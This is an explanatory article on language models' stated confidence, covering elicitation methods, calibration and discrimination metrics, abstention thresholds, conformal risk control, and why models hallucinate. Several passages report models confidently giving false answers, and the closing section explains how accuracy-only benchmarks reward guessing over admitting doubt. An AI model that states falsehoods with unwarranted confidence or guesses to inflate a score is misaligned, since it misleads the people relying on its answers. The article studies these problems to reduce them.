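# Why verbalised confidence matters for language models: selective answering, error mitigation and reducing hallucination

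## What verbalised confidence is, how it is scored and what it is for

Verbalised confidence is a language model's own statement, in a number or in words, of how likely its answer is to be correct. Many researchers call it stated confidence. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) give an example. They ask a model how many bolts of fibre a robe needs in total if it takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, and they request a confidence from 0 to 100 along with the answer. The model replies "3, 85%", where 3 is the correct answer and 85% is the verbalised confidence.

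Verbalised confidence is of interest because language models' mistakes are often hallucinations, which are plausible, confidently worded statements that are false. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point to invented court decisions and wrong drug dosages, which a lay reader cannot easily recognise as false. A confidence score with every answer would warn the reader of likely errors if it reflected how likely the answer was to be correct.

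Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) introduced the idea as "verbalized probability" in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They trained GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. Xiong and colleagues asked models to state their confidence without training them to do so. According to Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asking has since become the predominant method for models whose internals are inaccessible.

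### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software then picks one. These figures are the token probabilities. Researchers often work with their logarithms, the log-probabilities. To get a probability for a whole answer, they multiply along it:

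p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

If an answer has three tokens, each with probability 0.9, multiplying them gives the answer a probability of about 0.73. Longer answers tend to score lower because more probabilities are multiplied, so many researchers correct for length by taking the nth root, where n is the number of tokens (here the cube root, which gives 0.9).

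The model generated the "85%" in the robe reply as tokens, just as it generated the "3", and nothing forces that percentage to match the probability it assigned to the token "3". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that a model produces token probabilities whether or not anyone wants them, while someone has to ask for a stated confidence. They add that either measure can be reliable when the other is poor.

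White-box methods need access to a model's internals, such as its token probabilities, while black-box methods need only its text output. Xiong and colleagues wanted black-box methods, in part because the leading commercial services of the time returned only text. One such method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Another is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, which gives a confidence that the model didn't state itself. A common technique that also involves asking the model is white-box, because the researcher asks whether a proposed answer is true and then reads the token probability of the word "True".

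### Ways of asking

The robe prompt shows the simplest method, in which one reply contains both the answer and the number, but the choice of scale and the treatment of unusable replies still matter. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 leading models and asked each for a letter and a probability, where 100 means certain and 25 matches a blind guess among four options. It scored each reply without a usable answer as a random guess at 25%, because leaving these replies out would have made the models that refuse hard questions most often look better than they are.

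The scale also matters. Dai and Wang asked six models for confidence on the usual 0–100 scale and found that each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 numbers. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 in 68% of cases. On a 0–20 scale, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in every model they compared, though the gain was sometimes small. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, went from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure that adjusts for task difficulty.

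Another approach, used in *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), is to ask the model for its two or four best guesses with a probability for each, and take the guess with the highest probability as the answer. For the robe question, the model might put 3 at 80% and 4 at 15%. The idea comes from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering how they might be wrong. Another appeal is that giving more probability to one guess leaves less for the others.

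Researchers can also ask for confidence in a separate chat, a method Xiong and colleagues call self-probing. The model first answers the question in one chat. In a new chat, with no memory of the first, the researchers give it the question and that answer, labelled a "possible answer", and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. The reasoning is that people spot other people's errors more easily than their own. Tian and colleagues also ask in two steps, but within a single conversation, so the answer still appears as the model's own.

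That difference affects how much confidence a model states. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models all four options for each exam question, presenting each option either as the model's own earlier reply or as something the user had written. When the answer appeared as the model's own, the percentages it stated were 18 points higher on average, and its confidence in words rose by the equivalent of 27 points. The numbers also matched the facts less well. Self-probing therefore has some support beyond the analogy with people, but it requires a second call to the model for every question.

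Words can replace numbers in any of these set-ups. One prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and offers ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each with a probability range. If the prompt gives no ranges, the researcher has to supply them. Tian and colleagues did this in two ways. One used the meanings that 123 people gave to such phrases in a survey, and the other used how often the model was right when it used each phrase. The second method defines "likely" by the model's accuracy when it used that word, which may be quite different from the probability a reader has in mind.

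### What the number is for

Xiong and colleagues open their paper by briefly listing uses for confidence estimates: human-machine collaboration, risk assessment and error mitigation, selective generation, and reducing hallucination. In every case, a person or program has to act on the estimate, because the number alone does not change the answer.

When a person works with a model, the person acts on the answer, and the model's stated confidence affects what they pay attention to. A lawyer who sees a citation with 60% confidence looks it up, but one who sees 97% may spend the time on something else.

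Whoever would suffer the consequences of a mistake assesses the risk by combining the chance of error with the harm it would do. A 15% chance of error is tolerable when the worst outcome is a second trip to buy fibre, but not when the answer is a drug dose.

Error mitigation is the job of the operator, the company or team that runs the model for others. Tian and colleagues suggest that an operator could skip the least confident answers or let a human override them. ffrench-Constant and colleagues add that software could send a question to a stronger model, or use extra computation on it, when the model is unsure. When several programs run in a chain unsupervised, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense see confidence as the signal for whether the system should act, ask the user or stop.

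Selective generation means producing text only when it is likely to be good. The model, or the software around it, compares the confidence with a threshold and abstains below it, for instance by replying "I don't know". When questions have definite answers, this is usually called selective answering. Its two measures are coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and the false-answer rate, the share of those answers that are wrong. An operator can always lower coverage by raising the threshold, hoping to lower the false-answer rate as well.

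Reducing hallucination overlaps with selective generation and error mitigation. A hallucination is both false and confidently worded, so there are two ways to reduce them. The software can withhold the answer, as in selective generation, or the model can give the answer with an accurate statement of its confidence, such as "I am 40% sure". In the second case the answer is still false, but it is no longer presented as certain.

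For the last two uses, Xiong and colleagues cite papers that did not test stated confidence. For selective generation, they cite Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), who studied summaries and translations in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They measured how far a model's internal representation of a text lay from those of its training examples, and combined that distance with token probabilities to decide which outputs to withhold. For hallucination, they cite Xiao and Wang (2021), who used the spread of the token probabilities in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*. In one test, where a model turned tables into sentences, 99% of the sentences in the 5% with the least spread were faithful to the table, compared with 41% in the 5% with the most. Xiao and Wang then changed how the model's words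 were selected, to penalise uncertain choices. Both papers are good evidence that some signal of uncertainty can serve these purposes, but in 2023 it was an assumption that a model's stated confidence could serve them too.

### Ten answers, two models

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets seven right. Model A states 90% confidence in five answers, four of which are right, and 60% in the other five, three of which are right. Model B states 70% confidence in every answer.

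| | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so we can't tell whether the 85% on the robe question was well calibrated. Even five answers are too few for a firm verdict, because an exact match at 90% confidence would require 4.5 correct answers. Real tests use hundreds or thousands of questions.

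Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a number on the disagreement. The researcher sorts the answers into groups (bins) by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Model A's answers at 90% confidence are right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.10, and its answers at 60% confidence are right 60% of the time, a gap of zero. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.05. Model B has one bin and no gap, so its ECE is zero, the best possible score.

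Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the size of the numbers. Many papers call it failure prediction. The usual measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win, so that 0.5 is no better than a coin. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. For Model A, the right answer has the higher confidence in 8 pairs and the lower in 3, and the other 10 are ties, which gives (8 + 5) ÷ 21, or 0.62. For Model B every pair is a tie. (A plain "AUC" in a paper may be something else: in Tian and colleagues it is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage.)

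The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. A right answer at 90% costs Model A only 0.01, while the wrong one at 90% costs 0.81, and over all ten answers the average is 0.205. The score has a useful property. If an answer's true chance of being right is q and the model states p, the expected cost is

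(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is smallest when p equals q. A model cannot expect to improve its score by shading the number up or down.

Model B is better calibrated than Model A but has a slightly worse Brier score, because the score combines three components, which *EpiCaR* (2026) lists as calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are right, and for both models it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Model A's miscalibration at 90% adds 0.005 to its score. Its resolution, which measures how well it sorts answers into groups that differ in accuracy, subtracts 0.010. Both of these terms are zero for Model B.

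So Model B is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to trust. Its confidence scores imply that three of the ten answers are wrong, but not which three. Real models come close to this. In one test by Xiong and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave 100% confidence to every answer on a set of school mathematics problems and got 93.6% of them right. Its ECE was a respectable 0.064, but its confidence scores couldn't help a user tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

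Conversely, a model can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose Model C gives 95% to its seven right answers and 90% to its three wrong ones. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, and a threshold between the two values would catch every error. But the confidence values are poor probabilities, because the answers given 90% are never right. The ECE is 0.305 if the two values fall in separate bins, and 0.235 if a single bin covers everything from 90% to 100%. This sensitivity to the choice of bins is a long-standing criticism of ECE, and one reason ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank models by Brier score instead.

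### Which use needs which property

To filter a model's answers, an operator needs confidence scores that rank them. If the operator lets through only Model A's answers at 90%, coverage is 50% and the false-answer rate is 20%, compared with 30% for all ten answers. With Model B, any threshold lets through either all the answers or none. Routing answers and picking which ones to check also require ranking, because the operator is again choosing some answers over others.

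Better calibration does not help with that choice if the answers stay in the same order of confidence. If we read every 90% from Model A as 80%, its ECE falls to zero and its Brier score to 0.20, but its AUROC stays at 0.62 and the same five answers get through. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) found the same problem on exam questions in 16 African languages, using token probabilities as the confidence. Starting with the questions they were most confident about, seven models could answer only 7.6% of them while keeping their error rate no higher than in English. Recalibration lowered the ECE but did not change that share.

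Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense disagree and consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment. They argue for calibration by comparing two models that are both right 90% of the time, only one of which flags its errors. But flagging errors is discrimination, which is what AUROC measures. A model that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated by their own definition, yet it flags no errors. They do have a point about what a threshold means. An operator who has questions with known answers can find a good cut-off by trial, even for Model C. Without such questions, the operator can only trust that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

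Deciding whether an answer is worth the risk requires accurate probabilities. Suppose a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses five points (the error penalty). If Model A's stated confidence of 90% were accurate, answering would be worthwhile, earning 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points on average. But only four of its five answers at 90% are right, so together they earn four points and lose five. Overstating confidence by ten percentage points turns the expected gain into a loss, even if the model ranks its answers well.

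People working with a model need its confidence scores to be good at both ranking and calibration, because they read the number as it stands and can't tune a threshold. Reducing hallucination by withholding doubtful answers requires good ranking, while doing so by wording answers to reflect the model's uncertainty requires good calibration. Developers offer little help to anyone who wants to check a model for these properties in advance. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures.

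## Decision theory: what a confidence number is worth

Suppose again that a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right, a model that gives it expects to score

p − (1 − p) × L

Answering makes sense when this is at least zero, the score for abstaining. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) ≥ L, so answering pays when

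p ≥ L/(1 + L)

With no penalty, the threshold is 0% and a model should always guess. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule in this form, though the models tested rarely abstained even at high penalties. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) starts from the threshold t instead. A right answer gains 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, so the expected score from answering is positive when p is above t. Dividing both figures by 1 − t gives the earlier form of the rule, with one point for a right answer and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same threshold to explain why models guess.

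The expected score from answering is (1 + L) × (p − threshold), so answering below the threshold, or abstaining above it, lowers the expected score by (1 + L) times the distance between p and the threshold. With a penalty of 3, answering at 70% loses an average of 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 points, while answering at 30% loses 1.8. A misstated confidence does no harm as long as the stated figure and the true chance fall on the same side of the threshold.

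### The ten answers again

Model A from the previous section gives 90% confidence for five answers, four of them right, and 60% for five others, three of them right. Model B gives 70% for all ten and also gets seven right. The table shows their total scores.

| Error penalty | Threshold | Either model, answering everything | Model A, following the rule | Model B, following the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
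| 0 | 0% | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 75% | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −20 | −5 | 0 |

An operator who knows only that a model is right 70% of the time can let it answer everything or nothing. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, answering nothing is better and scores 0. Model A's confidence scores let the operator accept only the five answers at 90%, which earn four points and lose three, so the confidence scores are worth one point per ten questions. Model B's are worth nothing, because it reports 70% for every question, which is below the threshold.

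At penalties of 0 and 1, Model A's confidence scores are worth nothing either, because all ten answers clear the threshold and the model would have given them anyway. At a penalty of 9, the scores are harmful. The answers at 90% sit exactly on the threshold and would break even if that confidence were accurate, but they lose five points. Because only 80% of them are right, they are worth giving only when the penalty is below 4, so at penalties between 4 and 9 Model A loses points on them by following the rule.

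### Paying for a reviewer

Often the alternative to answering is to ask a person. Suppose a human reviewer is always right and costs k points per question, so that a reviewed question earns 1 − k. The model should then answer alone when

p − (1 − p) × L ≥ 1 − k, which rearranges to p ≥ 1 − k/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 3 and a deduction of 0.5 for review, the threshold is 87.5%. This is higher than the 75% threshold for abstaining because review is worth half a point and abstaining is worth nothing. If the deduction for review is a full point, the formula gives L/(1 + L) again, and if it is larger, abstaining is better than review.

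Model A has 90% confidence in five answers, which is above the 87.5% threshold, so it submits those itself and sends the other five to the reviewer. Its own five earn 4 − 3 = 1 point and the reviewed five earn 2.5, for a total of 3.5. Model B sends all ten to the reviewer and scores 5. If Model A's 90% confidence had been accurate, it could have expected 5.5 points, half a point more than full review. Because it was overconfident by ten percentage points, it scored 1.5 points less than full review.

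Real reviewers make mistakes too. If the reviewer is right with probability r, the threshold becomes r − k/(1 + L), which is 82.5% for a reviewer who is right 95% of the time. Model A would still keep the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and would still do worse than if it sent them to the reviewer.

### Chow's reject option

The reviewer rule is much older than language models. Chi-Keung Chow, who was writing about character-recognition machines in 1957, set out the best rule for rejecting doubtful inputs in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes the model as assigning one penalty to a misclassification and another to a rejection. Under this model, the machine should reject an input when the expected penalty for classifying it exceeds the penalty for rejecting it. In the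 example above, a wrong answer leaves the operator 1 + L points worse off than a right one, and a review deducts k points. Chow's rule therefore sends a question to the reviewer when (1 − p)(1 + L) exceeds k, which gives the threshold already derived.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the share of inputs the machine rejects at each threshold. An operator could therefore learn how often a system errs without checking any answers. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. For the answers Model A gives at 90% confidence, the calculation would put the false-answer rate at 10%, when the actual rate is 20%.

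It can be hard to put numbers on the harm of a wrong answer and of declining to answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that can hand control back to the driver. An operator without these numbers might fix the highest tolerable false-answer rate and answer as many questions as possible, or fix the coverage and make as few errors as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that the same kind of rule as Chow's solves both problems. The system answers when the chance of error is below a cut-off, declines when it is above, and if necessary tosses a weighted coin for questions exactly on it. Model A needs the coin to reach 70% coverage, because it has to give only two of the five answers in which it has 60% confidence. Its expected false-answer rate is then about 26%.

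Confidence scores only need to rank the questions correctly when the error rate or coverage is fixed, but they need to be accurate probabilities when the threshold is set from costs.

### Coverage against false answers

Plotting the false-answer rate against coverage shows every trade-off that a set of confidence scores allows. Geifman and El-Yaniv call this the risk-coverage curve. Model A's curve rises from 20% at half coverage to 30% at full coverage, while Model B's is flat at 30%.

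Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, measured such a curve for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 2,816 English exam questions. The confidence score was the gap between the log-probabilities of the two likeliest options, so the results are evidence about token probabilities, not stated confidence. The model was wrong on 43.9% of all the questions and on 9.8% of the fifth it was most confident about. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it would lose 76 points per 100 questions by answering them all and gain 12 by answering only that fifth.

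The same model's raw probabilities would have scored badly under the answering rule. Qwen gave its chosen option a probability above 99% on 69% of the questions, but only 66% of those answers were right. With a penalty of 9, they would lose an average of 2.4 points each. Mariya then divided the log-scores by a constant fitted on other questions (temperature scaling), which brought the probabilities into a range of about 27% to 83%. With these probabilities, the rule would abstain on every question and score 0.

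Mariya's other model, the Arabic-focused Jais-adapted-7B, is close to a real-world Model B. After the same correction, its expected calibration error on Arabic questions was only 0.042, but 98% of its confidence scores fell into two narrow bands around 30%. Its AUROC was 0.58, so its curve is too flat to be much use to an operator.

Risk-coverage curves are also unreliable at very low coverage, where a few answers determine the error rate. At a threshold of 85%, one of Terven and colleagues' filters released answers to only two of 2,000 trivia questions, both right, and one of 500 questions from another dataset, which was wrong, giving false-answer rates of 0% and 100%.

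### From classes to text

Summaries and translations can be partly good, so there is often no clear error count to plot. Ren and colleagues adapted the curve in 2022 and called the task selective generation, after selective prediction in classifiers. They drop the outputs with the worst scores and plot the average quality of the rest against the share dropped. For summaries, they measured quality as the median of three people's ratings from 1 to 5. They say abstaining can mean hiding the text or switching off the summary feature.

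They also found that a useful score can lose its value when the inputs change. They trained their summariser on BBC news articles. On similar articles, a score computed from its token probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.256 with human ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. On casual dialogues, the correlation fell to 0.068. Across all their test data, adding the measure of distance from the training examples raised the correlation from 0.300 to 0.422. With the combined score, the system withheld summaries of dialogues and Reddit stories first and those of BBC articles last.

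### Setting a threshold on held-out questions

An operator who doesn't trust a model's probabilities can choose the threshold on held-out questions, which have known answers and weren't used in training. But a threshold can look safe on a small set by luck. Model A made one error in five answers at 90%, which is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true error rate as high as 66%. Even with no errors, the operator needs 59 answers to conclude with the same confidence that the true rate is below 5%.

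Geifman and El-Yaniv turned this reasoning into a search for the loosest safe cut-off. They sort the held-out answers by confidence and try a series of cut-offs. At each one, they count the errors among the accepted answers and compute the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few. They also divide the permitted chance of failure among the cut-offs tried, because the best of several attempts is more likely to have been lucky. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, they asked for an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% probability. The classifier classified 78.6% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

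Conformal methods use a different argument, which compares a new case with earlier ones. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied it to Google's Gemini Pro. They sampled several answers to each question, asked the model which of them agreed, and used the amount of agreement as the confidence score. With n held-out questions and a target α, they take the loosest threshold for which

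(held-out questions answered wrongly + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 held-out questions and a target of 5%, the threshold may let through four wrong answers. The extra one in the formula allows for the new question also turning out wrong. This works because the operator's threshold is at least as strict as the loosest one that lets through at most five wrong answers across all 100 questions, including the new one. If the new question is equally likely to be any of the 100, the chance that it is among those five is at most 5%. This step assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new questions is equally likely.

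The result is a bound on wrong answers as a share of all questions. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a system that answers one question in ten and gets half of those wrong still meets a 5% target. Agreement between samples also cannot reveal an error that the model repeats every time, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge.

A conformal guarantee can hold even when the confidence scores are nearly useless. Mariya used conformal prediction to build sets of options that should contain the right answer 90% of the time, and the sets did so for both models in both languages. But Jais's sets in Arabic contained 89% of the options on average, and randomly chosen sets would need only 90% of the options to contain the right answer as often.

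### Bounding the false-answer rate

Most users care more about the false-answer rate, which is harder to bound. Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of wrong answers, but it may remove right answers faster, so the false-answer rate can go up. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the standard conformal method can then fail "arbitrarily badly", and offers a bound that depends on how many places the threshold moves in the ranking when one question is removed from the data. If the model ranks its answers well, the threshold should hardly move. If the error rate stays near the target over a long stretch of the ranking, removing a single question can move the threshold a long way.

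Suppose the target is 10%, there are 999 held-out questions, and the threshold moves by five places on average. Angelopoulos's formula then allows an excess of 2 × 0.9 × 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.9 percentage points. However, when the target is the false-answer rate, the excess has to be divided by coverage, as Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*. At 20% coverage, the excess is 4.5 points, which raises the bound from 10% to 14.5%.

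They also construct a case in which an earlier method, which takes the loosest threshold that passes its test on held-out data, exceeds its target error rate even though the new questions come from the same source. Their own method starts from a strict threshold with a proven safety margin and loosens it by a limited number of places. The margin is coverage multiplied by the gap between the target and the error rate. If the strict threshold answers 40% of questions with 4% errors and the target is 10%, the margin is 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.024. With 999 held-out questions, their formula allows 26 more places, which adds less than three percentage points of coverage. When the margin is too small to certify, the system abstains. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) reports such failures as a result, counting how often no threshold passes a method's test.

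### What breaks the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that new questions resemble the held-out ones. Terven and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. They asked the model whether its answer was true, as in the white-box method described earlier, and recalibrated the resulting probability on 500 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA. Their filter released answers above thresholds of 65% and 85%. If the probabilities had been accurate, at most 35% of the released answers would have been wrong. On new TriviaQA questions, 23.0% were wrong, but on NQ-Open, another factual question set, 63.6% were. A selector they trained to recognise right answers did better, with error rates of 14.5% on TriviaQA and 43.0% on NQ-Open. On NQ-Open, the selector still scored lower than a system that always abstains.

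This calibration had no formal guarantee, so the result does not refute any of the theorems, but it shows how large the damage can be when their main assumption fails. Some of the apparent errors came from the automatic grader, which accepted only exact matches. A reviewer checked 75 of the NQ-Open responses and found 19 correct ones that the grader had marked wrong. The guarantees also depend on grading, because a bound computed from a grader's verdicts applies only to errors as that grader counts them.

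A guarantee can also hold on average but fail for a particular group. If an operator sets a threshold on mixed medical questions, the error rate may be well above the target in surgery and below it in pathology. Changing the model or the prompt also changes the confidence scores, so the operator then needs to set the threshold again.

None of these theorems establishes that a given model's confidence numbers are accurate, or even that they rank its answers correctly. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities fed into it are wrong. Terven and colleagues make a similar point about the answering rule, which can make abstaining the better choice but does not ensure that a model's estimate of its chance of being right is accurate. How accurate the numbers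 need to be depends on the decision. With a penalty of 3, Model A's overconfidence was harmless when the alternative was to abstain, because its true accuracy of 80% still cleared the 75% threshold. The overconfidence did harm once a reviewer was available, because the threshold rose to 87.5%, above the model's true accuracy.

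## Why models guess instead of admitting doubt

Most tests of language models don't penalise wrong answers, so a model scores best if it always guesses. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that this scoring is one of two reasons models state falsehoods when they could say "I don't know". The other is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text.

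In the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Errors from error-free text

A model can pick up falsehoods from its training text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that it would make errors even if everything in the text were true. Their proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a text is valid. They divide all the plausible texts a model might write into V valid ones and E errors. In the judging task, half the examples come from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task, because it gives every text a probability. It accepts a text if that probability is above 1/E and rejects it otherwise. The share of examples it misjudges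 then sets a minimum for how often it writes errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The model can misjudge by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid answer. It accepts an error only if it gives that error a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Each error makes up only 1/(2E) of the examples in the judging task, so the model writes any error it accepts at least twice as often as that error appears in the task.

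The model can also reject valid texts. Suppose the ones it rejects make up 30% of the training text, and therefore 15% of the judging task. If the model's output resembles the training text, about 30% of what it writes will also fall below the cut-off. Valid texts below the cut-off can make up at most V/E of the output, because there are only V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest of the 30% must be errors.

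The last term, δ, allows for models whose output does not resemble the training text in this way. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the training text that does.

For example, suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the cut-off is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off, so the model rejects them all, including the right one. The right date makes up half the judging task, so the misclassification rate is 50%. δ is zero because no date is above the cut-off. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

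A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. If the training text always gives a date, δ is 1 for such a model, so the formula no longer gives a minimum error rate. But pretraining discourages this behaviour by favouring models that give the training text a high probability. Whenever δ is above zero, the model could fit the text better by scaling all its probabilities above the cut-off up or down by the same factor.

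Kalai and colleagues describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration, and conclude that a model that does not hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. This kind of calibration is different from the calibration of stated confidence. A model that answers "I don't know" far more often than people do in its training text is miscalibrated in their sense, but any percentages it states could still be accurate.

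### Facts that appear once

A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern links a name to a birthday. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

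The argument uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose the training text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them concern people whose birthday is stated only once. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further statements would concern people whose birthdays are not in the text. The training text contains no information about those dates, and the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats them as if they were drawn at random after training. The model can then only guess, or raise δ by abstaining more often than its training text does.

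The full bound again has correction terms. With N training examples, it holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ share appearing once − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, 2/E is about half a percentage point, but the third term can be large. With a million examples, the third term is 11.8 points, so even if δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is 7.7%, well short of 20%. With 100 million examples, the term is 1.5 points and the minimum is 18.0%. The bound can't be raised much, because the supplement also describes a model that comes close to it. That model memorises every birthday it has seen, guesses the others at random, and abstains as often as the training text does.

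Kalai and colleagues point out that models rarely get capital cities wrong, which fits the theory because capitals appear many times in training text. But books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, and models are notorious for inventing references. Rare facts are therefore not the whole explanation, although this is consistent with the bound, which is only a minimum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that some models are also bad at representing certain kinds of information. Their clearest example is an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. It can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the "she" or "he" comes too early in the sentence. If both are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

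These results apply to models straight after pretraining. Developers then train models further, partly to reduce hallucination, and the theorems don't rule out success. The preprint describes a simple system that never hallucinates, which uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions and a calculator to do arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

### What accuracy scoring rewards

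Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is then never the best choice, however uncertain the model is, because some answer always has a chance of being right. A model that guessed a thousand unknown birthdays would get two or three right and about 997 wrong, but would still score higher than a model that abstained on all of them.

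Kalai and colleagues showed the effect by testing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first gave the models no instructions about scoring, then repeated the test with a note that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instructions | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instructions | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
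| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without instructions, o4-mini has the higher accuracy, despite giving almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini comes out ahead.

The figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini could identify, to some extent, which questions it was likely to get wrong. When told to guess instead of abstaining, it answered an extra 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 6 percentage points. Assuming it did equally well on the questions it had answered before, it got only about 9% of the extra ones right, compared with 43% of the original ones. This doesn't show that it could have estimated its confidence accurately as a number.

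Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten benchmarks used in popular leaderboards, including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, in which another model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. But its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so a plausible made-up answer may score higher than "I don't know".

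Stated confidence offers a way around this incentive. If a benchmark grades only the answer, and the grader accepts a hedged answer as an attempt, "7 March, 1% confident" scores the same as "7 March". A model can therefore guess and still warn the reader, though accuracy scoring gives it no reason to add the warning.

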